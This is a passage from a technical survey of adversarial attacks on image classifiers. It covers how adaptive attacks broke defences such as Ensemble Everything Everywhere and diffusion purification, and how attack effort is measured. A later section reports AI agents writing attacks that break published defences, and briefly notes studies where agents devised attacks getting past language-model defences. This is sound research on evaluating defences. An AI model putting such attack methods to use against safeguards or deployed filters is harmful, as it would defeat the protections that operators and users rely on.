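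Ensemble Diversity, by contrast, was broken mainly by using more computation. It trains several networks to agree on the correct class but rank the wrong ones differently, which should make it harder to fool all of them with one change. Its inventors tested it with many attacks, but several were closely related to PGD, and they ran those for only ten steps, each a tenth of the permitted change. Ten steps of that size are only just enough to reach the limit from the original image in a straight line. Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack in stages, on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 0.01.

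| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| original, 10 steps | 48% |
| steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three runs | 7% |
| adding a boundary attack, 20 steps | 5% |
| repeating the boundary attack | 0% |

The boundary attack works in the opposite direction from PGD. It starts from a heavily altered image that the network already misclassifies, then moves along the edge of the misclassified region towards the original. It succeeded on the images where PGD failed, which suggests that those images had adversarial examples that were hard to find by starting near the original.

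At the larger limit of 0.02, the inventors reported 30.4% accuracy for the ensemble and 27.8% for an adversarially trained network. An attacker with the larger limit can also use every change allowed under the smaller one, so the ensemble's true accuracy at 0.02 is also 0%. Tramèr and colleagues had found the original comparison suspicious because a defence trained without adversarial examples was unlikely to beat one that trains on them.

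They compare three more of the thirteen defences with adversarial training. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Mixup inference blends the input with other images and averages the predictions. Asymmetrical adversarial training gives each class its own detector and may reject an input. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ perturbation limit of 8/255.

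| Defence | Before | After the new attack | Adversarial training without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | over 40% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | over 40% |
| Mixup inference on an adversarially trained network | about 57% | 43.9% | 42.5% |
| asymmetrical adversarial training, generative version | 55% | 37% | more than 37% |

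None of the four defences was clearly harder to attack than adversarial training alone. Mixup inference scored 1.4 points higher, but Tramèr and colleagues ran only 50 attack steps against it because each step took a lot of computation, and they expected more steps or repeats to lower its accuracy. ME-Net and k-winners-take-all did worse than adversarial training alone because, like thermometer encoding, they weakened the attack used in training.

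The asymmetrical defence shows that an attack can be improved by choosing a better objective, without much more computation. The defence's inventors used an attack that raised the score of the highest-scoring wrong class, but it could do so by raising every detector's score together, which leaves the prediction unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn, with 100 steps for each. Doubling the steps and using ten restarts gained only one more point.

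### The argument against automated attacks

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that researchers can't automate adaptive attacks. Their informal principle is that for any attack, someone can build a defence that blocks it but isn't robust. Their results support this, since no single attack would have broken all thirteen defences they studied. AutoAttack had earlier been used on four of the thirteen, and on two of those it succeeded only partly, while an attack designed by hand succeeded completely.

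The principle applies to any attack fixed in advance, but it doesn't rule out an automated procedure that reads a new defence's code, forms a hypothesis about its weak point and writes a new attack. Tramèr and colleagues describe doing this by hand, using existing techniques. They found, for example, that one defence took a logarithm and then an exponential. These operations cancel out mathematically, but they made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing them was simple once someone had noticed them.

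### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a 2024 defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, looked more credible than most. It feeds a network several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions and takes a prediction from several of the network's layers. An operation called CrossMax then combines the predictions by rescaling the scores so that no single layer or class dominates, and giving each class its third-highest score across the layers. An attacker therefore has to fool several layers at once.

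"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, as measured by AutoAttack, without any adversarial training. It also showed that an attack aiming for "cat", with no limit on how much it could change the image, drew cat-like features on a blank image. Adversarially trained networks behave this way too, and the result suggested that attacks could follow the defence's gradients.

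Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its public code, which gives a slightly weaker version than the best in the original paper. They first applied the planted-example test from Zimmermann's group. The original attack found the planted example only 60% of the time, far below the 95% that the test requires. They then built a stronger attack, with these results at an L∞ limit of 8/255:

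| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| the same, averaging gradients over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| more averaging, more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| combined with a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues made their attack's largest single gain on CIFAR-10 by replacing CrossMax with a plain average, attacking that easier network, and using the resulting images against the full defence. CrossMax had been hiding the gradient, and the images worked on the full defence even though they were generated without it.

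Computation mattered as well. Because the defence adds new noise each time it runs, the attack averages up to 100 gradients per step, or up to 80,000 passes per image over 400 steps. Extra steps added little beyond a certain point. A second attack went from 15.3% to 13.8% on CIFAR-10 when run for 1,000 steps instead of 100.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues did not attack an adversarially trained network, but results at the same perturbation limit exist for other architectures. On CIFAR-10, the original adversarially trained network from Mądry's group has 44.04% robust accuracy on RobustBench. On CIFAR-100, the early-stopped network of Rice and colleagues had about 28% accuracy under PGD. The figures from Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues come from only 100 test images, but the gaps are too wide for sampling error to explain.

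The attackers also made a mistake. Their first attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the permitted change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so some changes were up to ten times too large. Fort discovered the error, and the table gives the corrected results. The attackers now save the altered images and check them with a separate program, which would be sensible for defenders too.

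### Diffusion-based purification

Diffusion-based purification is a defence that makes each step of an attack take a lot of computation. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise gradually. The defence adds random noise to an input, removes it over several steps with the diffusion model, and classifies the cleaned image. This is meant to remove the adversarial change along with the noise. DiffPure is the best-known version.

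To attack the whole defence, PGD needs the gradient through every denoising step, and it has to average over the random noise. Suppose there are 20 denoising steps and the attacker averages 20 gradients in each of 200 iterations. One run then takes

2 × 200 × 20 × 20 = 160,000

passes through the diffusion model per image, compared with 400 passes through a classifier for plain PGD of the same length. Memory is a further obstacle, because the backward pass normally needs the stored results of every denoising step. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) describes how most evaluators therefore took the shortcut of ignoring the defence in the backward pass.

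That shortcut assumes the defence returns nearly the same image it received. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares several purifiers and finds that the assumption holds for blurring and JPEG compression but not for diffusion models, which noticeably change even clean images. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure on diffusion-based defences to gradients that vanish or explode over the many steps, the memory required, and the randomness of the process.

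Better attacks lowered the estimates of DiffPure's robustness. *ADBM* (2024) reports an attack with exact gradients, more iterations and more averaging than earlier work, which left DiffPure with 45.83% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In its literature review, *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites this figure and another re-evaluation. Both re-evaluations found that the original tests had overestimated the defence. *ADBM* also proposes a rival purifier, which was an incentive to attack DiffPure hard.

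With 45.83% remaining, DiffPure no longer has a clear lead over adversarial training. That figure is close to the 44.04% of the original adversarially trained network and below the 53.42% that early stopping achieves. The architectures differ, and a defence with random outputs doesn't have a single robust accuracy in the usual sense. Still, DiffPure has kept more robustness than the other new defences discussed here, and attacking it took much more computation than attacking adversarially trained networks.

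*Keep It Real* (2025) illustrates how much computation it can take to attack a diffusion purifier. It first trained a separate network to imitate the purifier, so that it could use the imitation's gradients. This took about 2,000 GPU hours and didn't produce a successful attack. It then attacked a weaker purifier with only nine denoising steps, through which it could compute the exact gradient. After 100 iterations, nine of the 64 initially correct images (14.1%) were still classified correctly. The attack took two days on two high-end A100 processors, or about an hour and a half of processor time per image.

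The count of nine images is pessimistic for the defender because the purifier sometimes misclassifies an image after an unlucky random draw, and an attacker who tries 100 versions has many chances to get one. Researchers disagree about how to treat this. An attacker can't know random numbers that the defender hasn't drawn yet, so the randomness is a legitimate part of the defence, unlike a secret design. But *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) found that these purifiers can't remove adversarial changes when the attacker knows the random draws. Most of their robustness comes from unpredictability, which adversarially trained networks don't depend on.

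The newest evaluation method makes exact-gradient attacks more practical. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) stores only some of the intermediate results and recomputes the rest during the backward pass, so memory use no longer grows with the number of denoising steps, although the recomputation takes extra time. Evaluators can therefore compute exact gradients even for purifiers with many steps, and can also average over the noise.

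The DiffBreak attack (2025) alters broad patterns in the image instead of fine detail, and diffusion models tend to leave such patterns in place. In *TARO* (2026), it reduced the accuracy of two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. DiffBreak doesn't keep within an L∞ limit, so this result isn't comparable with the 45.83%. The new purifier that *TARO* proposes held up substantially better, including against images made to fool DiffPure. So far only its inventors have tested it, as was once the case for every other defence in this section.

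### AI agents as attackers

If designing an attack takes judgement more than new ideas, an AI agent might be able to do it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language models the code of published defences and asked them to write attacks. Their benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, has 51 implementations of real defences, which they selected from thousands of papers and managed to run, and 24 defences rewritten as simple teaching exercises. An attack counts as successful if it reduces accuracy to less than half of what it was on clean images.

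The agent works through four tasks: running the defence, making it differentiable, trying a one-step attack, and extending that to PGD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real defences in the first version, completed these tasks for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 defences respectively, so it broke 21% of them. It also broke 54% of the exercises. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences.

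Most failures happened before the agent had a usable gradient, often because of messy or outdated code. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library. The remaining failures are more relevant to the claim about automation. When a gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction, the agent never found a remedy, and Tramèr and colleagues considered finding one impossible to automate. Giving the agent a published attack on the same defence didn't help much.

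Results improved within months. The later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that a combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the exercises. Claude Opus 4, the best single model that Carlini and colleagues name, broke 30% and 79%. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the figures probably understate what current agents can do.

The maximum possible score is also below 100%, because the benchmark includes some adversarially trained networks that may be as robust as claimed. The original network from Mądry's group would narrowly avoid counting as broken, since it keeps slightly more than half of its clean accuracy under attack. The agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, which makes repeated attempts easy.

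Defences for language models have had a similar history. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks got past defences that had seemed effective in earlier tests. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents working without human help developed algorithms for attacking language models, and these outperformed more than 30 existing ones. The paper proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum test for any new defence.

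## How should attack effort be measured, and does a costly attack protect anyone?

Whether one defence takes more effort to attack than another can depend on whether effort is measured in iterations, seconds or queries. Even a large difference protects only against an attacker for whom the extra effort matters. It is usually trivial for someone with a copy of the network, but may not be for someone who can only send inputs to a deployed system.

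### Units of effort

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| iterations | the steps in one run | the passes that each step needs |
| restarts | the runs from different starting points | the length of each run |
| passes | forward and backward computations | the size of the network and the speed of the code |
| wall-clock time | seconds on a particular machine | how much of the time is due to that machine or its software |
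| queries | inputs sent to a deployed model | everything the attacker computes elsewhere |
| human work | time spent designing and tuning the attack | the cost of running it |

The unit used to measure effort can change a comparison between attacks. Against AT-50% on SVHN, Stutz and colleagues measured an error of 38.4% after 40 iterations with backtracking and 37.7% after 60 iterations without it. The attack with backtracking used a third fewer iterations, but backtracking adds a forward pass to each one, so both runs took 120 passes.

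Passes and seconds can disagree too. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks and recorded both units. These are three of their results for L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Passes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1,990 | 282 |
| basic iterative method (PGD without a random start) | 1,988 | 692 |
| APGD (PGD with automatic step sizes) | 1,530 | 712 |

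PGD and the basic iterative method are nearly the same algorithm, but their implementations came from different software libraries, and one took two and a half times as long as the other. APGD needed the fewest passes but took the most time.

The time an attack takes also depends on whether the work can run in parallel. An attacker with eleven processors can run eleven restarts at once, but must do the 1,000 iterations of a single run in sequence. A defence that forces longer runs therefore delays this attacker more than one that forces extra restarts.

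Human work is the hardest kind of effort to count, and papers seldom report it. Stutz and colleagues say that PGD's step size was much harder to tune under L1 and L0 limits, but their published budgets cover only the final attacks, not the trials used to choose the settings. The work of coming up with the idea to start from the original image isn't counted in any budget either.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack removes much of the tuning. Croce and Hein introduced it in 2020 as a fixed set of attacks that an evaluator can run without choosing any settings. On a dataset with ten classes, the standard version consists of:

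- APGD maximising the cross-entropy, in one run of 100 iterations
- APGD aimed at each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with 100 iterations for each
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, also in nine runs of 100 iterations
- Square, a random search that uses only the network's outputs, with 5,000 queries

An image that withstands all four attacks takes about 8,800 passes, roughly a quarter of what PGD-Conf used on each image in the original CCAT experiments.

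APGD starts with a step size of twice the permitted change, ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then continues from the best point so far. PGD-Conf's backtracking starts with small steps and shrinks them after every failed step. With ε = 0.03, APGD starts at 0.06 and can't reach PGD-Conf's initial step size of 0.001 before iteration 87 of 100. If CCAT's confident adversarial examples lie on narrow peaks, APGD may jump over many of them for most of its run.

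The choice of loss is a bigger problem for a defence with a reject option. The targeted version of APGD maximises the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = (z_t − z_y) / ( z₍₁₎ − ½(z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎) )

Here z_t is the network's raw score for the target class and z_y its score for the correct class, while z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the ratio unchanged, so a network can't weaken the attack simply by producing very large scores. Confidence, however, does depend on the size of the scores. Suppose an attack can reach either of these two images:

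| | Target class | Correct class | Each of the other eight | DLR | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first image | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| second image | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.12 |

Both have the wrong label. The second has a far higher DLR, but a classifier with a threshold of 0.40 would reject it and accept the first.

AutoAttack also drops an image from later runs once it has found a perturbed copy that the classifier mislabels. This saves computation when the classifier must always answer. Against CCAT, it can end the search too early, because nearly every image has a mislabelled copy and the evaluator needs to know whether any copy is mislabelled with high confidence. In tests by Chen's group, AutoAttack found some confidently mislabelled copies that HCMOA had missed, so it is still worth running alongside an adaptive attack.

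A short, fixed budget suits adversarial training better, because attacks on it usually find most errors early. For instance, AT-50%'s error on CIFAR-10 did not rise after the first 40 iterations of PGD-Conf.

### Attack strength at a given cost

AttackBench allows each attack at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, then scores it by how small a change it needs to produce a wrong label. Cinà and colleagues plot the network's accuracy against the size of the change and measure the area under the curve, A. They compare it with A*, the area for an imaginary attack that achieves the best result of all the tested attacks on every image:

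optimality = (ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*)

Here, ρ is the accuracy on clean images and ε₀ is the size of change at which the imaginary attack always fools the network. If ρ is 0.9, ε₀ is 10, A* is 3 and A is 3.6, the score is 5.4/6, or 90%.

Two versions of APGD led the L∞ ranking on CIFAR-10, with average scores of 97.6% and 97.5%. No first-place attack in any category used a fixed step size, which supports automatic step sizes in general. No attack scored 100%, so combining attacks found smaller changes than any single attack did.

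Restarts can make an attack weaker when the budget of passes is fixed. One library ran APGD from five random starts by default, while the original code used one. The extra runs used up the passes before the attack could try smaller changes, which explains most of the gap between the 90.9% and 26% scores in the first section.

Cinà and colleagues consider their budget large enough for attacks to converge. One of their nine networks was trained with CCAT, but the benchmark ignores that network's reject option and counts any wrong label, which is much easier to produce than a confident wrong label. A test that required confident errors would need a larger budget. With backtracking, 2,000 passes allow only 667 iterations, and most of the rise in CCAT's error on SVHN came between 200 and 1,000 iterations.

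A better loss can reduce the computation an attack needs without any change to the network. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, combined the two losses that AutoAttack uses, computing the first gradient from the cross-entropy and then switching to an untargeted form of DLR. The best version of their attack adds a few early steps that push each image away from its tenth-ranked class. The table gives robust accuracy and attack time on adversarially trained networks, with an L∞ limit of 8/255 and 100 iterations per run.

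| Dataset | Cross-entropy only | DLR only | Best hybrid | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.28% (272 s) | 68.23% (276 s) | 67.44% (275 s) | 67.29% (1,938 s) |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.06% (213 s) | 39.59% (216 s) | 38.94% (215 s) | 38.81% (1,241 s) |
| SVHN | 68.27% (732 s) | 66.21% (739 s) | 64.72% (742 s) | 64.02% (4,965 s) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 37.43% (648 s) | 32.52% (647 s) | 31.40% (648 s) | 31.28% (3,294 s) |

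On every dataset, the hybrid came within a percentage point of the targeted attack in a fifth to a seventh of the time. The order of the losses mattered, since starting with DLR and switching to cross-entropy left 69.55% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a weaker attack than using DLR throughout. Al-Najjar and Jelasity found a smaller time saving, between 41% and 47%, when they used five restarts on four networks from RobustBench.

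An evaluator who knew only the targeted attack would have overestimated the effort needed to find these errors by a factor of five to seven. Any estimate of the effort needed to attack CCAT could likewise be too high, although this particular improvement may not carry over to CCAT, because neither loss rewards confidence in a wrong class.

### Error against compute

A curve of robust error against computation is more informative than a single value of either. It shows how soon the attack starts to succeed, how fast the error grows, and whether it is still growing when the evaluator stops. The horizontal axis should count passes, preferably on a logarithmic scale, because attack budgets range from about a hundred passes to tens of thousands.

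The published results for PGD-Conf on SVHN give a few points on such a curve. The next table shows the average rise in error, in percentage points, per doubling of computation. The first three rows lengthen a single run that starts from the original image, and the last adds ten random starts to the 1,000-iteration run.

| Passes per image | What the attacker adds | AT-50% | CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
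| 120 to 600 | 160 iterations | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| 600 to 3,000 | 800 iterations | 1.6 | 7.7 |
| 3,000 to 6,000 | 1,000 iterations | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 3,000 to 33,000 | ten random starts | 1.4 | 4.5 |

AT-50%'s curve starts high and gradually levels off. CCAT's is almost flat up to 600 passes, then rises steeply. The error levels off at about 23% if the attacker continues the same run, but climbs to 38.5% if the attacker uses new starting points. CCAT's curve stays below AT-50%'s throughout. On CIFAR-10, however, the two curves cross somewhere between 6,000 and 33,000 passes, so which defence looks better depends on how many passes the attacker is allowed.

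There are no points between 600 and 3,000 passes, so CCAT's steep rise could be gradual or sudden. Evaluators could fill such gaps with almost no extra work by recording when the attack first succeeds on each image.

The curve also depends on the attack. On the SVHN networks that Chen's group trained, PGD with backtracking caused an error of 35.9% with 30,000 passes. If the error rose by 4.5 points with each doubling of passes, it would be about 40% at 54,000. HCMOA, which uses 54,000 passes, caused an error of 54.7%. An evaluator should therefore plot the highest error that any known attack causes at each number of passes, and expect later attacks to raise the curve.

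### Attackers with a copy of the network

An attacker who has the network's weights can work offline and pays only for computation. The timings by Al-Najjar and Jelasity imply about 7,000 passes per second on one H100 processor, assuming they attacked the whole CIFAR-10 test set. At that speed, the 33,000 passes of PGD-Conf take about five seconds per image, even on a network much larger than CCAT's. If the processor costs $3 an hour, attacking each image costs less than half a cent.

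Attacks also get cheaper over time. If the price of computation halved five times, a 1,000-iteration run would cost less than a 40-iteration run does now. Human work is a larger obstacle, but only for the first attacker, because others can reuse a published attack. AI agents can also now write some attacks for a few dollars. Attackers can reuse the altered images too, because CCAT gives the same answer to the same image every time. An image that gets through once will keep getting through until someone changes the network or the threshold.

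Encryption also relies on the amount of computation an attack needs, since an attacker could in principle try every key. But each bit added to a key doubles the number of keys, so designers can make a full search infeasible for any attacker. CCAT can be attacked with only a few seconds of computation, and it has no known setting that increases that amount in this way.

An attack's long running time gives more protection when the attacker has a deadline. Suppose someone wants to alter live video and gets each frame only moments before the classifier does. An attack of 1,000 iterations takes 25 times as long as one of 40, however many processors the attacker has, and may be too slow. It would still work on any image the attacker could prepare in advance.

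### Attackers who pay for each query

Someone without a copy of the network has to learn about it by sending inputs, and the owner can charge for these, limit them or watch for suspicious patterns. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, study attacks on systems that filter out bad content, such as malware or pornographic images. They argue that counting all queries equally misses most of the cost. An input that the system flags as bad may lead the owner to restrict or close the attacker's account, so they propose the measure

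cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where c₀ is the cost of any query and c_flagged is the additional cost of a flagged one.

Existing attacks do badly on this measure because about half or more of their queries are flagged. The HopSkipJump attack needed 3,591 queries to fool an ImageNet classifier with a median change of 8/255, and 1,789 of them were flagged. RayS, a more efficient attack, needed 328 queries, of which 244 were flagged.

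Many of these queries serve to locate the boundary between two labels on a line that runs from an image the filter accepts to the one the attacker wants to get past it. Suppose the boundary could be at any of 1,000 positions. A binary search finds it in ten queries, about half of them flagged. Moving one position at a time from the accepted end takes up to 1,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. Moving in large steps first and then in small ones takes up to about 63, with two flagged. If an ordinary query costs 1, the totals are:

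| Search | Flagged query costs 10 extra | 100 extra | 10,000 extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| binary | 60 | 510 | 50,010 |
| large steps, then small | 83 | 263 | 20,063 |
| one position at a time | 1,010 | 1,100 | 11,000 |

Each search takes the least effort under one of the three query weightings. An attack that uses few queries in total can therefore be the worst choice against a system that penalises flagged queries.

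Debenedetti and colleagues used such searches to reduce flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Their version of RayS needed between 103 and 181 flagged queries, less than half as many as the original, but two to three and a half times as many queries overall. The trade-off was much worse under an L2 limit, where their stealthiest attack cut flagged queries by a factor of at most 1.8 but sent at least 350 times as many unflagged ones.

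They also attacked a commercial detector of pornographic images. The modified RayS needed 79 flagged queries and the original 172, both for a visible median change of 32/255. The service charged the same for every query, so flagged queries carried no extra penalty. The counts indicate how many an attacker would have to risk on a stricter system.

A rejection by CCAT means only that the network's confidence was low, so it is not a flag in this sense. But an owner could treat a burst of rejections from one account as a sign of an attack. CCAT might then have an advantage over adversarial training, because an attacker would have to search through a region where the network rejects almost everything. Searching along a line from another image might also fail. On handwritten digits, CCAT has low confidence in most blends of two images. If the same is true of photographs, the search could stop near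 the other image, far from the one the attacker wants to alter.

A user with a poor camera could set off such an alarm, because CCAT rejected every CIFAR-10 image with certain types of noise. An attacker could also prepare images on another network and send only the finished ones, which would leave few rejections for the alarm to detect.

Nearly all the evidence on CCAT concerns attackers with a copy of the network. Stutz and colleagues' black-box attacks found far fewer errors in CCAT than in AT-50% on SVHN, and somewhat fewer on CIFAR-10, so CCAT may better resist attackers limited to queries. But these attacks had access to the network's probabilities and used more than half a million evaluations per image, with no penalty for rejections. Debenedetti and colleagues stopped at 1,000 flagged queries because they considered more unrealistic against a system that monitors its users.
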